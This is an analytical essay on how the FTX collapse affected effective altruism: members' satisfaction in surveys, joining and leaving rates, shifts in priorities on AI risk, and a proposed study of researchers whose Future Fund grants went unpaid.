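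However, different people answered before and after the collapse. Rethink Priorities points out that more engaged members tend to take the survey early and are also more satisfied. In 2022, average satisfaction was 7.40 among highly engaged respondents and 6.84 among less engaged ones. If, for example, the highly engaged had made up 70% of respondents before the collapse and 50% after it, average satisfaction would have fallen by 0.11 points (0.2 × 0.56) without anyone becoming less satisfied.

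Engagement can't plausibly explain the whole fall, though. The highly engaged share of respondents would have had to fall by more than 50 percentage points to lower average satisfaction by even 0.3 points. The researchers also fitted separate curves for different levels of engagement, and satisfaction fell at every level. After adjusting for engagement, they found that satisfaction was slightly higher in early November 2022 than in 2020, then dropped below the 2020 level after the collapse. The unadjusted yearly averages, 7.26 in 2020 and 7.16 in 2022, don't show either change.

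A colleague at the same organisation also doubted the result, because the curve seemed to slope slightly downwards before the crisis. If satisfaction was already falling, part of the later drop would have happened without FTX. The colleague suggested writing that the crisis "was associated with, and may have caused" lower satisfaction. Sleegers replied that the slope was mostly a product of the model. A smooth curve has to bend gradually, so a sudden drop on 8 November pulls down the fitted values for the days before it. When he used only the answers from before about 9 November, the slope disappeared. This answers the objection, but nine or ten days are too few to establish much of a trend either way, and the people who answered on the first day probably differed from those who answered a week later.

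Sleegers was more worried about who had answered, and in particular that the crisis might have drawn in people who wanted to express their dissatisfaction. The report also raises the opposite possibility, that the people most upset by FTX ignored the survey or left EA altogether. Either could substantially change the size of the measured fall. If one in ten of the people who answered after the collapse came only to complain and gave a rating of 4, excluding them would raise the later average from 6.95 to 7.28, and the fall would be 0.1 points rather than 0.4. If instead, for every ten people who answered, one more would have given a 4 but was too disillusioned to respond, the later average would have been 6.68 with everyone included, and the fall about 0.7.

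When asked about this, Rethink Priorities compared the 80.1% who agreed to answer the FTX questions with the 83.1% who had agreed to answer some optional "extra credit" questions earlier in the survey period. The shares are similar, so few people seem to have refused specifically because the subject was FTX. However, while men were about equally willing to answer both sets of questions (81.8% and 81.9%), the share among other respondents fell from 85.7% to 76.3%. These other respondents also expressed more concern about FTX on several questions. They are a minority, so their lower participation barely changes the overall percentages, but it suggests that the subject affected who was willing to answer.

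The check also covers only people who had already opened the survey, so it can't detect anyone who deleted the invitation or anyone who took the survey because they were angry.

It is also unclear why satisfaction fell further some weeks after the collapse, as the survey team later noted. People may have become less satisfied as they learned more about the fraud and about who had known Bankman-Fried, or the later respondents may have been less satisfied to begin with. ChatGPT also came out in those weeks, but there is no obvious reason it would have lowered satisfaction with effective altruism.

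Even so, the collapse very probably lowered satisfaction. Sleegers defended the causal wording by saying that several kinds of evidence agree, which is a good argument because their weaknesses differ. The recalled drop compares each person with themselves, so differences between early and late respondents can't explain it, but it relies on memory. The daily ratings avoid that problem but compare different people. Both suggest a fall of roughly a third to half a point. A small group of angry newcomers could have distorted both figures, but it could not explain why 58% of respondents had new concerns about EA's central organisations. None of this evidence covers people who stopped answering, so it can't show the effect on everyone who was a member in October.

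### The follow-up a year later

When the results appeared, one reader expected them to look significantly worse by March. Rethink Priorities had permission to contact about 1,600 respondents again and planned to do so within two or three months, but the follow-up ran from 11 December 2023 to 3 January 2024. The researchers emailed earlier respondents who had agreed to further contact, announced the survey on the EA Forum, and received 398 responses.

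Average satisfaction in the follow-up was 6.77, compared with 6.99 among people who had answered after the collapse in 2022. The follow-up also linked some people's answers across the two surveys.

| Comparison | Change in satisfaction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All respondents in each survey | −0.22 | −0.41 to −0.05 |
| Matched respondents only | −0.41 | −0.86 to −0.01 |

Both comparisons start *after* the collapse, so they measure what happened over the following year, not the initial drop.

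The matched respondents are the stayers in the identity, so their change of −0.41 is the within-person term. The overall change was −0.22, so the remaining +0.19 must come from composition. Taken literally, these figures mean that individuals' satisfaction fell by almost twice as much as the published averages show, and that changes in who answered hid nearly half of the decline. Evaporative cooling would also make the composition term positive if it applied to satisfaction.

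The recorded answers make it possible to divide the +0.19 further. The matched respondents averaged about 7.4 in the 2022 survey, so after a fall of 0.41 they averaged about 6.99 a year later. (This happens to equal the whole sample's average in 2022.)

| Term | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Stayers: later minus earlier average | 6.99 − 7.40 | −0.41 |
| Exits: stayers minus everyone, in 2022 | 7.40 − 6.99 | +0.41 |
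| Entries: everyone minus stayers, a year later | 6.77 − 6.99 | −0.22 |
| Total | | −0.22 |

According to this breakdown, the people who disappeared after 2022 were less satisfied than those who stayed, and so were the people who appeared for the first time. The first result fits with disillusioned members leaving. The second is odd because recent joiners were more satisfied than earlier ones in the full EA Surveys of both 2022 and 2024.

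The way respondents were recruited explains both results better than changes in EA's membership do. "Leaving" here only means not answering a small follow-up survey. Most of the 2022 respondents didn't answer it, and they may have been as involved in EA as ever. To be matched, people had to agree to further contact and then respond again a year later. The researchers expected people who agreed to emails to be somewhat more satisfied than average, and they found that respondents who came through the email were more satisfied than those who came from elsewhere, mainly the Forum. The Forum post also advertised a survey about harassment, which may have attracted people with complaints. A satisfied email group and a less satisfied Forum group would produce a positive exit term and a negative entry term even if nobody had joined or left EA that year.

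The estimates are also too imprecise to show any composition effect. The interval for matched respondents easily includes −0.22, the change among all respondents. Treating the two estimates as independent gives a 95% interval for the composition term of about −0.3 to +0.7. The matched respondents are in both estimates, but allowing for that overlap would not make the composition estimate of 0.19 conclusive. The width of the matched interval suggests that the researchers linked well under 100 people. The decline among matched respondents was 0.26 standard deviations, with an interval that just includes zero.

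Part of that decline may also be regression to the mean. People gave permission for further contact when they took the first survey, and those who felt unusually satisfied with EA that day were probably more likely to agree. Their satisfaction would tend to fall back towards its normal level even in an uneventful year.

The matched answers can also be used to check how well respondents remembered their satisfaction. After the collapse they rated it 7.4 on average, but a year later they remembered it as 6.9. Either they were thinking of a later low point, or memory can be wrong by almost as much as the 0.54-point drop that people recalled in December 2022.

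One reader inferred from the distribution of satisfaction scores that the unhappiest people had stopped answering the survey. Between the two surveys, ratings of 9 and 10 became less common and ratings from 3 to 5 more common, but ratings of 2 hardly changed and almost nobody gave a 1. The reader reasoned that a general fall in satisfaction should have made the lowest scores more common too. The researchers thought the idea was neat but the sample was too small to support it. Very few people had chosen the lowest ratings in either survey, so a handful of answers could create or remove the pattern.

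The full 2024 EA Survey gives another reason not to read much into the follow-up. Average satisfaction was 7.11, close to the 7.16 of 2022 and well above the follow-up's 6.77. Just after the collapse, the most engaged members were clearly more satisfied than moderately engaged ones. This difference was no longer clear in the follow-up, but in the full 2024 survey the highly engaged were again half a point more satisfied than the less engaged. Satisfaction may have dipped and recovered, especially among committed members, or the follow-up may have reached an unusual group of people.

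Even a precise estimate of the year's decline would not isolate the effect of FTX. When the follow-up asked people why they might be dissatisfied with EA, only 13% of the 304 who answered named the FTX crisis as a very important reason. Others mentioned the OpenAI board's attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023 (4%) or scandals involving harassment (3%). Broader complaints were more common, including EA's choice of causes (22%) and its leadership (20%). FTX may have contributed to some of these complaints, for example by making people less willing to defer to leaders they had trusted, but we can't tell how much from the answers.

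### From satisfaction to beliefs about AI

Respondents to the same survey also rated how highly EA should prioritise AI risk, and those ratings are better evidence of their beliefs about how dangerous AI is. The questions about satisfaction and trust don't measure those beliefs, and neither does the question about EA's principles, which concern how to do good.

Satisfaction could still affect the average belief indirectly, if the dissatisfied members who left held different views about AI from those who stayed. There is some reason to expect this. In the 2022 survey, people who gave more priority to *longtermist* causes, which aim to protect the long-run future and include reducing AI risk, were more satisfied with the community. Rethink Priorities found that they were also less concerned about FTX on all four questions in the table above, while people who gave more priority to global poverty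 and mental health were more concerned. One reader predicted that without reform the community would become "more longtermist and hardcore".

The researchers doubted that the survey supported this. When asked whether EA should look very different after the crisis, mildly engaged members averaged about 4.2 on a seven-point scale, only slightly higher than the average of about 3.7 among highly engaged members. Both groups might also want the community to become broader. More importantly, satisfaction did not fall significantly more in one group than in another. Longtermists were more satisfied than others before and after the collapse, but the survey did not show that FTX had widened the gap.

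Satisfaction is also too weakly correlated with cause priorities for departures due to ordinary dissatisfaction to change the community's average priorities much. The correlation between satisfaction and the priority given to longtermist over other causes was 0.25. Suppose that 10% of members left and were one standard deviation (about 1.7 points on the ten-point scale) less satisfied than those who stayed. If they differed from the stayers only as this correlation predicts, they would be 0.25 standard deviations less longtermist, and their departure would make the community more longtermist on average by 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025 standard deviations. Even if 20% left and were two standard deviations less satisfied, the average would rise by only 0.1 standard deviations.

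The shift would be larger if people left because of AI. In the follow-up, 16% of the people who gave reasons for dissatisfaction named an excessive focus on AI, existential risk or longtermism as a very important reason. These people disagree with the community about AI, so losing them would raise the average in a survey of AI beliefs much more than losing the same number of people who were angry about FTX.

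## Who left and who stopped joining after FTX

Members were less satisfied with EA after FTX collapsed, but dissatisfied people often stay. In October 2023, an anonymous EA Forum user compiled public data on people's behavior. The post, *How has FTX’s collapse impacted EA?*, relies mostly on numbers from CEA and from EA Funds, which takes donations and makes grants.

| Measure | Before the collapse | After the collapse | What it counts |
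|---|---|---|---|
| EA Newsletter subscribers | +289 a month | −153 a month | Sign-ups minus departures |
| New giving pledges | 2022 rate | About 70% lower | New pledgers only |
| Monthly donors to EA Funds | Up on the year before in every month since 2017 | Down 10% on the year before, later 20% | New and returning donors |
| Monthly logged-in Forum users | +143% in the year to October 2022 | No change in the year to August 2023 | New and returning users |

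(People make the pledges through an organisation called Giving What We Can, and the standard pledge is 10% of income.)

The donor figures changed within weeks. In the previous five years, on average, EA Funds had 36% more donors in December than in November, because many people give at the end of the year. In December 2022 it had only 6% more.

80,000 Hours, which gives career advice and introduces many people to EA, was an exception. Its website traffic, newsletter sign-ups, podcast listening and applications for advice dipped in the first half of 2023 but had recovered by the third quarter. A member of its outreach team suggested that EA as a whole had returned to a normal rate of growth after an unusually good second half of 2022. The post disputes this, and it is clearly right about two of its measures, which fell rather than growing more slowly. The newsletter shrank after years of growth,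 and EA Funds had fewer donors in September 2023 than in any month since November 2020.

The newsletter figure needs a correction, though. A CEA analyst commented that a data error had put the September 2023 subscriber count at 58,136 instead of 58,742. If the post used the lower number, the average loss since December was about 86 subscribers a month rather than 153. The analyst added that the total had been flat since the middle of the year.

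### Missing newcomers and extra departures

Most of these figures are net changes, so they can't show whether FTX drove members out or kept newcomers away. Suppose that before the collapse 600 people joined the newsletter each month and 311 left, for a gain of 289. A monthly loss of 153 after the collapse could mean that the number joining fell to 158 while the number leaving stayed at 311, or that the number joining stayed at 600 while the number leaving rose to 753. The identity from the first section requires separate figures for joining and leaving, because the people who leave and the people who join can have different beliefs.

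The author of the post knew this and listed the figures that would help:

- for EA Funds, how many donors were new and how many earlier donors had lapsed, and whether the lapsed ones were longstanding or recent
- for the newsletter, sign-ups and cancellations separately, with people's reasons for cancelling
- for Giving What We Can, whether existing pledgers were still keeping their pledges
- for EA's conferences, applications rather than attendance, which depends on venues and admissions
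- for local groups, how many new groups and members there were.

The author expected cancellations to reflect disillusionment with EA or its leaders, and a fall in sign-ups to reflect cuts in outreach funding.

The available evidence points more towards fewer people joining than towards more people leaving. New pledges are the one measure in the table that counts only people joining, and they fell the most. The 80,000 Hours staff member also thought the newsletter was advertised mainly in an introductory essay on EA's website, and traffic to that page had dropped to its lowest level since 2017. If the staff member was right, sign-ups would have fallen even if every existing subscriber was content, and the newsletter and web traffic figures are partly the same evidence counted twice.

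It's less clear that the scandal itself put newcomers off. Between November 2022 and February 2023, Rethink Priorities interviewed university students outside EA, most of whom had never heard of the movement. Of the 233 who had heard of it, only 13 mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried. People about to make a big commitment were probably better informed. Luke Freeman, who led Giving What We Can, thought some potential pledgers had backed out at the last stage because EA looked less attractive, and that existing pledgers had become less willing to recommend it to others.

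### What else could explain the decline

One reader pointed out that high inflation and falling cryptocurrency prices could also have reduced donations. The author replied that the timing did not fit. US inflation had begun rising sharply in the spring of 2021, and Bitcoin had lost about two thirds of its value in the year before FTX failed, yet EA Funds kept gaining donors until November 2022. Cryptocurrency prices also had no obvious connection with how many people used the Forum.

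This reply works well for the number of donors but poorly for the amount donated. EA Funds received 23% less in the first nine months of 2023 than in the same months of 2022, and 57% less than in the same months of 2021. These figures imply that donations had already fallen about 44% from 2021 to 2022, before the collapse, though the author notes that 2021 was an unusually strong year. Freeman also dated the decline in large donations to early 2022, when technology and cryptocurrency fortunes shrank.

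A publicity campaign for *What We Owe the Future*, a 2022 book on longtermism, made the months before the collapse look unusually good. Views of EA's homepage rose from 10,000–20,000 a month to about 50,000 in October. Freeman thought the post overstated the fall in pledges because of the campaign and because pledges are seasonal. But his daily figures showed a sharp drop in new pledgers in mid-November, and he believed that FTX had done more damage than most EAs recognised. The campaign can't explain the newsletter's reversal, since the newsletter had been growing steadily for more than two years.

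The hardest rival explanation to rule out is that EA organisations stopped recruiting. Around the time of the collapse, the board of Giving What We Can's parent organisation told Giving What We Can to pause its year-end campaigns, as part of the legal response to the crisis. Giving What We Can also seems to have held no pledge drive in January 2023, when new pledges were 80% lower than a year earlier, although they were still about 70% lower in the following months. CEA and many other organisations reduced their outreach too. The author accepted that reduced outreach could explain much of the newsletter's decline, but thought it was less likely to explain the change on the Forum.

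FTX caused these pauses, so they are consistent with the claim that the collapse slowed EA's growth. But they make the slowdown weaker evidence that people turned against EA, because someone who never saw an appeal to take the pledge hasn't rejected EA. The figures from 80,000 Hours fit this explanation, since it spent very little on marketing in the last quarter of 2022 and more in 2023, and it had recovered within a year.

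Other events affected the 2023 figures. Early that year, EA had further controversies, including one over sexual misconduct, and Freeman thought that these and FTX had made each other worse. ChatGPT probably raised the figures. One reader argued that anyone who had known in September 2022 how much interest in AI was about to grow would have predicted faster growth for EA, so EA could have suffered a real loss even if its figures stayed flat. That is true only if people who became worried about AI would have joined EA, and some may have gone straight to AI safety groups instead.

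Estimates of overall growth are inconclusive. *Estimating EA growth rates*, a CEA analysis from about the same time, covered 14 organisations. According to one reader's summary, growth in early contact with EA slowed from 73% in 2022 to 30% in 2023. Growth of 30% is still fast, and the 2022 figure includes people who searched for effective altruism because of the scandal. Another reader concluded that early growth had stalled, based on the two measures with the longest records, web traffic and newsletter subscribers.

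The break in November 2022 is too sharp and appears in too many measures to be a coincidence, so FTX very likely reduced the number of people joining EA. How many members it drove out is much less certain.

### Leaving the name and leaving the work

In the December 2022 survey, Rethink Priorities found that 38% of respondents were less likely to associate themselves with EA *publicly* because of the crisis. The October 2023 post called this figure alarmingly high but left out the word "publicly". That omission makes the answer sound like an intention to leave, when the 38% also includes people who meant to stay but keep quiet about it.

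The follow-up survey a year later asked what people had stopped doing.

| Change reported in the follow-up survey | Share |
|---|---|
| Stopped referring to "EA" but still promoted its ideas or projects | 31% |
| Temporarily stopped promoting EA | 15% |
| Stopped taking part in online EA spaces | 7% |
| Permanently stopped promoting EA ideas or projects | 6% |
| Stopped attending EA events | 6% |
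| Stopped working on any EA projects | 4% |
| Stopped donating to EA causes | 3% |

For every person who had stopped all EA work, about seven had dropped the name but kept promoting the ideas. Many in the larger group might count as leavers by self-description, but in practice they had stayed.

Dropping the name "EA" doesn't seem to have been a first step towards leaving. People who reported one of the other changes tended to report several, but those who had stopped saying "EA" were, if anything, slightly less likely to have made most of the others. The more drastic changes were also rare among people whose satisfaction was above the midpoint of the scale, while dropping the name was common among both satisfied and dissatisfied members. Many probably did so for tactical reasons, because "EA" had become a liability in conversations with journalists, officials or employers.

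The 4% is about 17 people out of 398, and it is probably too low for the community as a whole, since people who had given up on EA were unlikely to respond. Respondents also reported that their involvement had changed over the year, with 39% saying it had fallen and 29% saying it had risen. People also get busy, change jobs and lose interest in ordinary years, and without a similar question from before FTX there is no way to tell how unusual these changes were.

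*Thoughts on EA, post-FTX*, an essay drafted in February 2023, suggests that a substantial number of people were leaving silently. Its author knew good people who were disillusioned or burnt out and leaving, and described the disillusioned as older, more independent-minded and more academically successful than average. Surveys and conversations would miss many of them because they had already left.

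A researcher from Rethink Priorities agreed that such departures could bias the surveys but had seen little evidence of them. He thought EA had recently grown too fast to be losing many members. This argument is weak because a large intake can hide a large loss. More usefully, he proposed asking current members how many people they knew who had left, and running a "non-EA Survey" of people who had dropped out or decided not to join. Rethink Priorities had discussed the second idea but lacked the staff and money for it.

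### Did the departures make EA more worried about AI?

If evaporative cooling followed the FTX collapse, the people who left could have been those least committed to EA or those least worried about AI. The evidence differs for these two possibilities.

The survey gives little support to the hypothesis that the crisis mainly drove out less committed members. If it had, those members should have been the readiest to distance themselves from EA in public, but Rethink Priorities found that highly engaged members were neither more nor less likely than others to say they would. Highly engaged members were also more concerned than others about EA's central organisations and their leaders, and trusted CEA less, though they were less concerned about EA's principles.

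These answers fit an objection from a reader of *EA is probably undergoing “Evaporative Cooling” right now*, who argued that the people most likely to leave were those who cared most about accountability and evidence. The reader cited the purchase of Wytham Abbey, a manor near Oxford, as a conference centre as a decision such people couldn't accept. The reader also expected some people to leave because they feared for their careers or didn't want the bad publicity, and thought that only this last group was a clear case of evaporative cooling. Another reader reported that much of the criticism of the manor on Reddit came from EA sympathisers, who had thought the movement was about efficient, transparent charity.

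The survey doesn't prove the objection right, because engagement measures how involved people are rather than how firmly they believe, and people can be concerned about leaders without leaving. Highly engaged members often have jobs and friends in EA, so they may be angrier than others but still less likely to leave.

In the survey, people who gave higher priority to global poverty and mental health were more likely to say that FTX had made them less willing to associate with EA publicly, while those who gave higher priority to longtermist causes, including AI risk, were less likely to say so. If people acted on these answers, the members who left would have given AI a lower priority than those who stayed, and the average priority of AI would have risen without anyone changing their mind.

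Differences in willingness to answer probably didn't cause this pattern. In a comment on the results, Rethink Priorities divided respondents into people who favoured longtermist causes, people who favoured other causes, and people who rated all causes highly. The first two groups were about equally willing to answer the questions on FTX, while the third, which included many newer members, was less willing.

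The objection about accountability is compatible with this pattern. Someone who joined EA for its rigorous approach to global health may be among its most committed members and the least interested in AI. If she left, the remaining members would be less committed to EA on average but would give AI a higher priority.

The size of the effect depends on how much departure rates differed between groups. Suppose a community has 100 members, and half rate the priority of AI at 4.5 out of 5 while the other half rate it at 3, for an average of 3.75.

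| Leavers among those who rate AI at 3 | Leavers among those who rate it at 4.5 | Average afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 3.77 |
| 20% | 10% | 3.79 |
| 40% | 10% | 3.90 |

Even if the sceptics are twice as likely to leave, the average barely moves. A quarter of the community would have to leave, most of them sceptics, to raise it by 0.15 points. The published figures show no sign of departures on that scale, although they would be hard to detect in the surveys. So evaporative cooling may well have happened after FTX, but it was probably too weak to explain a large change in how EAs rank AI.

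Many people who were very worried about AI may also have left because they lost income, if leaving is measured by jobs or grants instead of self-description. FTX had funded AI safety research, and people who favoured longtermist causes reported more short-term harm to their mental health even though they had fewer concerns about EA.

To decide the question, a researcher would need people's ratings of AI from before the collapse, linked to a record of who later left. The ratings exist for everyone who answered the EA Survey in its first nine days in 2022, and for respondents to earlier surveys. CEA has records of who attended its events and used its online services, which the researcher could match to the ratings with people's consent. If the leavers had rated AI lower than the stayers did, and the gap was larger than in an ordinary year, that would be evidence of cooling caused by the crisis.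 The researcher could test the objection about accountability by looking at the leavers' earlier engagement and their reasons for leaving. Interviews with the leavers would also show whether any had changed their minds about AI before they left, which attendance records can't show.

### Newcomers or returning members?

*CEA is growing again* (Li, McCurdy and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of people taking part in CEA's programmes fell moderately in 2023 and 2024, then grew by 20–25% in 2025, more than the 7.5–10% CEA had aimed for.

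| Level of involvement | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring EA | 47,000 | 58,000 |
| Actively involved | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Committing to impact | 3,900 | 4,900 |
| In a high-impact job | about 2,250 | about 2,700 |

Each level except the last includes everyone at the levels below it in the table. The last level counts people who had taken part in a CEA programme in the previous three years and whose LinkedIn profile showed a job that CEA considers high-impact.

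New 10% pledges also rose by 24% in 2025, according to Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation*. The newsletter had almost 64,000 subscribers by February 2026, the highest count given here, but it would have had about 70,000 if it had kept growing at the pace it had before FTX collapsed.

The number of participants can recover without the people who left coming back. CEA counts participants each year using only that year's activity, except at the last level. Someone who attended a conference in 2021, left after FTX and returned in 2025 adds one to the 2025 total, and so does a student who had never heard of EA before. But they affect the group's average beliefs differently, because the returning member partly reverses the earlier exit, while the student brings beliefs formed after ChatGPT.

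Growth was fastest in activities that CEA had expanded or that mainly attract beginners. CEA held nine introductory conferences instead of three, and their attendance rose from 409 to 1,095. About 9,200 more people viewed at least three pages of its redesigned website. Three page views is a very loose definition of membership, and this increase could account for most of the 11,000 additional people "exploring EA".

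On the Forum, where many longstanding members used to meet, the number of people who logged in rose by only 1%. The number who read at least 20 posts and wrote something fell from 1,809 to 1,798. If many former members had returned, the Forum would probably have been busier, though some may have come back to events without using the Forum.

Most of the growth at the last level came from people who had already taken part in CEA's programmes and then found a high-impact job. The other 30% or so came from people who were already in such jobs and had their first contact with CEA. Neither group is obviously made up of returning members. Because of the three-year window, the 2025 count can even include people who last attended an event in 2022, cut all ties with EA after FTX and carried on with the same kind of work.

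There are some signs that people are using the EA name again. In *Building sustainable momentum* (2026), the chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) describes morale as much higher than in 2023 and 2024, and members as more willing to speak publicly for EA. One job applicant had avoided anything that would put EA on her CV, then read an April Fools' post mocking people who hide their connection to the movement, felt embarrassed and applied. Her case alone can't show whether she is typical of the 31% who had dropped the name, and CEA has an interest in reporting good news about the community it is trying to grow.

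The growth in 2025 therefore probably came mostly from newcomers and from existing members who became more involved. CEA could check this by counting how many of its 2025 participants had been active before November 2022 and absent in 2023 and 2024. It has names and email addresses for people at its conferences, but not for most visitors to its website or people at local groups' introductory events. Its target for 2026 is another 10–15% growth at each level, regardless of whether the people are new or returning.

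## Researchers who lost FTX Future Fund grants

Everyone in EA lived through the FTX scandal, so there is no unaffected group to compare them with. The financial losses varied more. When FTX went bankrupt, some AI safety researchers had already received their grants from its Future Fund, while others were still waiting for theirs. If the unpaid researchers later left the field at a higher rate than the paid ones, the missing money is a likely reason, since the scandal affected both groups.

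Nobody appears to have published this comparison, but some of the necessary records exist, and a study of late grants to American medical researchers shows how it could work.

### The fund and its unpaid promises

The Future Fund launched in February 2022 and aimed to spend between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year on improving humanity's long-term prospects. By June, it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. It classed 76 of them, worth $20 million, as work on artificial intelligence.

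| How the fund chose projects | All grants | AI grants | Value of AI grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | 60 | $11 million |
| Open call for applications | 69 | 15 | $5 million |
| Chosen by staff | 25 | 1 | $5 million |

(The AI amounts add up to slightly more than $20 million because of rounding.)

The regranting programme let more than 100 people outside the fund give away budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars each. Staff usually approved the regrantors' choices within 72 hours, after checking mainly for possible harms and conflicts of interest. Nearly four in five AI grants came through this programme, and about two thirds of all regrants were under $50,000. The typical AI grantee was therefore probably an individual or a small project, often one the regrantor already knew.

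The fund kept growing over the summer and had awarded $160 million by 1 September, according to Fortune (2022). *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates from the fund's grant database that about $32 million went to AI safety between February and August. By the same analysis, Open Philanthropy, probably the field's largest funder, spent about $46 million on AI safety in all of 2023.

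The fund's staff resigned on 10 November 2022 and warned that they were unlikely to be able to honour many of their commitments (Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*). Bloomberg News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's Red Flags Were Seen in All Corners of His Empire* cites a person familiar with the fund who put the unpaid grants at about $90 million. That is more than half of the $160 million awarded by September, though the fund may have promised more in the autumn.

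Howcroft (2023) interviewed one of the unpaid grantees, Korbinian Kettnaker, for *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*. Kettnaker had started a PhD in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge in October 2022, expecting $158,000 from the fund to cover his fees and living costs. None of it had arrived by November. His college gave him until 31 January to find other funding, and when he couldn't, he asked to put his place on hold for the rest of the academic year and left.

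Grantees who had already received their money risked having to return it, because a bankrupt company's creditors can sometimes reclaim its past payments. *Thoughts on legal concerns surrounding the FTX situation* (2022), by Open Philanthropy's managing counsel, explained that payments made after about 11 August 2022 were the most at risk. Claims on earlier payments were harder to prove but could go back two years, which covered every grant the fund had made.

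By 2024, FTX's estate had recovered about $70 million from more than 50 non-profits without going to court, according to Molly in *FTX Examiner Report*. Molly also knew of many recipients of less than $50,000 who had received letters demanding repayment. The estate's deadline for suing grantees passed in November 2024 (*The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*), so some of them had spent two years not knowing whether they would be sued.

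### Replacement money

Other funders offered help within days. Nonlinear, a small organisation that funds AI safety projects, opened an emergency fund on 13 November for grantees who needed less than $10,000. An intern there later wrote that about 40 people had applied and that Nonlinear had approved about ten of the most urgent requests. On 21 November, High Impact Professionals' *A job matching service for affected FTXFF grantees* offered to connect people who had lost their funding with employers.

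Open Philanthropy had far more money, but it was also cutting back. On 10 November, it warned in *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* that it would have to become more selective, and it paused most new longtermist grants. Six days later, it published *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees*, a call for people affected by the fund's collapse who worked on AI risk, biosecurity or building the longtermist community. The call covered both grantees who were still owed money and those who wanted to set aside what they had received in case they had to return it. Open Philanthropy promised to consider the value of continuity, but otherwise applied its usual criteria with a higher bar, and expected to reject what might be a sizeable fraction of the applications.

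There is no published total for this rescue effort. Open Philanthropy lists $753,162 for individual grantees who were changing careers and records its replacement grants to organisations separately.

### How the comparison would work

A researcher would start with archived copies of the fund's grant lists. Bloomberg News counted roughly 200 recipients on the fund's website, but the list was out of date when FTX failed. An organisation can lose a grant without losing any staff, so the study should follow individuals, including employees whose salaries came from a grant.

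The researcher would then need to find out how much each person was still owed on 11 November 2022, probably by asking them. The best measure of exposure is the amount owed as a share of the person's income, rather than the size of the grant. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) shows why. It compares labs whose renewed grants from the US National Institutes of Health arrived more than 30 days late with labs whose money arrived on time. Every lab had won its renewal, so the late ones were not simply the weaker ones.

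In labs that depended on a single grant of this kind, a delay made staff 3 percentage points more likely not to be working in the US afterwards, an increase of about 40%. The effect was 6.1 points for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. The study found no effect for faculty or in labs with several such grants, which could presumably pay people with other money. Among Future Fund grantees, an independent researcher living on one unpaid grant would be much more exposed than a professor with a university salary. If unusually many professors with unpaid grants also left, the cause would probably be something other than the missing money.

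Grantees whom the Future Fund had already paid in full are the closest comparison group, because the same fund chose them. However, grants approved in the autumn were more likely to be unpaid than those approved in the spring, and autumn grantees may have been newer to the field. A study should therefore compare grantees whose grants the fund approved at about the same time and through the same programme.

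People with grants from other funders provide a second comparison group, one that faced no threat of repayment claims. The Long-Term Future Fund is the best candidate because its median AI safety grant was about $25,000, compared with $257,000 at Open Philanthropy. It paid out 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023 (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, *April 2023*, 2023). Only grants made before the collapse would be suitable, because some later ones may have gone to people who had just lost FTX money.

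The researcher would look up what everyone was doing in November 2023, 2024 and 2025. A single follow-up is not enough, because after three months Kettnaker would have counted as having left his studies, even though he might have returned the next autumn. The main outcomes are staying in AI safety, moving to an AI company and leaving the field, but safety jobs at companies should be counted separately from jobs building their products.

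*Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (2026) tracks exits with a standard method from medicine, the Kaplan–Meier estimator. It multiplies together the shares of people who stay in each period:

**Share remaining = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × (1 − d₃/n₃)**

Here *n* is the number of people still in the field at the start of a year and *d* is the number who leave during it. Suppose that of 40 unpaid grantees, eight leave in the first year, four in the second and two in the third. The share remaining is 32/40 × 28/32 × 26/28, or 65%. If 80% of paid grantees remain, losing a grant has raised the share who leave within three years by 15 percentage points. The method can also use people whose later jobs the researcher can't trace, by counting them only until they disappear from the records.

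Before tensions between the US and China began, the scientists in that study who were later exposed to them had left research at about the same rate as others. That comparison would be hard to make for Future Fund grantees, because the fund had existed for only nine months and many of them may have been new to the field. The exposed scientists were also more likely to switch research topics, even before they received a new grant. A study of AI safety should also check whether people who kept the same job had switched topics.

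Measuring the effect on beliefs requires grantees' estimates of AI risk from before the collapse. Some had published one, and others had rated the priority of AI in an earlier EA Survey, whose answers the researcher could use with their permission. The researcher would ask stayers and leavers the same question again, and use difference-in-differences to compare the unpaid grantees with the paid ones.

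### How selection and rescue would distort the results

The Future Fund chose people partly for their views, but it did so for paid and unpaid grantees alike, so this shouldn't bias the comparison between them much. It does limit how far the result applies to other researchers. People convinced that AI is dangerous may have accepted lower pay to keep working on safety, so others might leave more readily after losing a grant. Someone who already put the chance of catastrophe at 90% also had little room to become more worried. Comparing the fund's grantees with another funder's carries a greater risk of bias, because the two funders may have preferred people with different views, who could have reacted differently to ChatGPT.

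Rescue money is a larger problem for the exit estimate. Leaving out grantees who quickly found another funder could bias the estimate, even though they lost little, because Open Philanthropy chose whom to help and may have favoured people who were more likely to stay anyway. Suppose it rescued half of the 40 unpaid grantees in the example and would have favoured half of the 40 paid grantees had they applied.

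| Left within three years | Unpaid | Paid | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People Open Philanthropy favoured | 2 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 0 points |
| Everyone else | 12 of 20 | 6 of 20 | +30 points |
| All grantees | 14 of 40 | 8 of 40 | +15 points |

If the researcher leaves out the rescued grantees but keeps everyone who was paid, the difference is 60% minus 20%, or 40 points. This is too large even for the grantees who were not rescued, for whom the effect is 30 points. Keeping all grantees avoids the error and gives 15 points, but that is the effect of losing a grant when half of those who lose one get replacement money. It would not apply to a future collapse in which nobody offers any.

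To decide how selective to be, Open Philanthropy ranked nearly all its longtermist grants from the previous 18 months, along with some made by FTX funders, and divided them into tiers. From then on it would fund work of tier 4 quality or better, and tier 5 under certain conditions. By value, about 40% of its own past longtermist grants met the stricter standard and 70% met the looser one. FTX grantees just above and just below the cutoff were presumably similar, so comparing them would show the effect of replacement funding without much bias from the funder's judgement.

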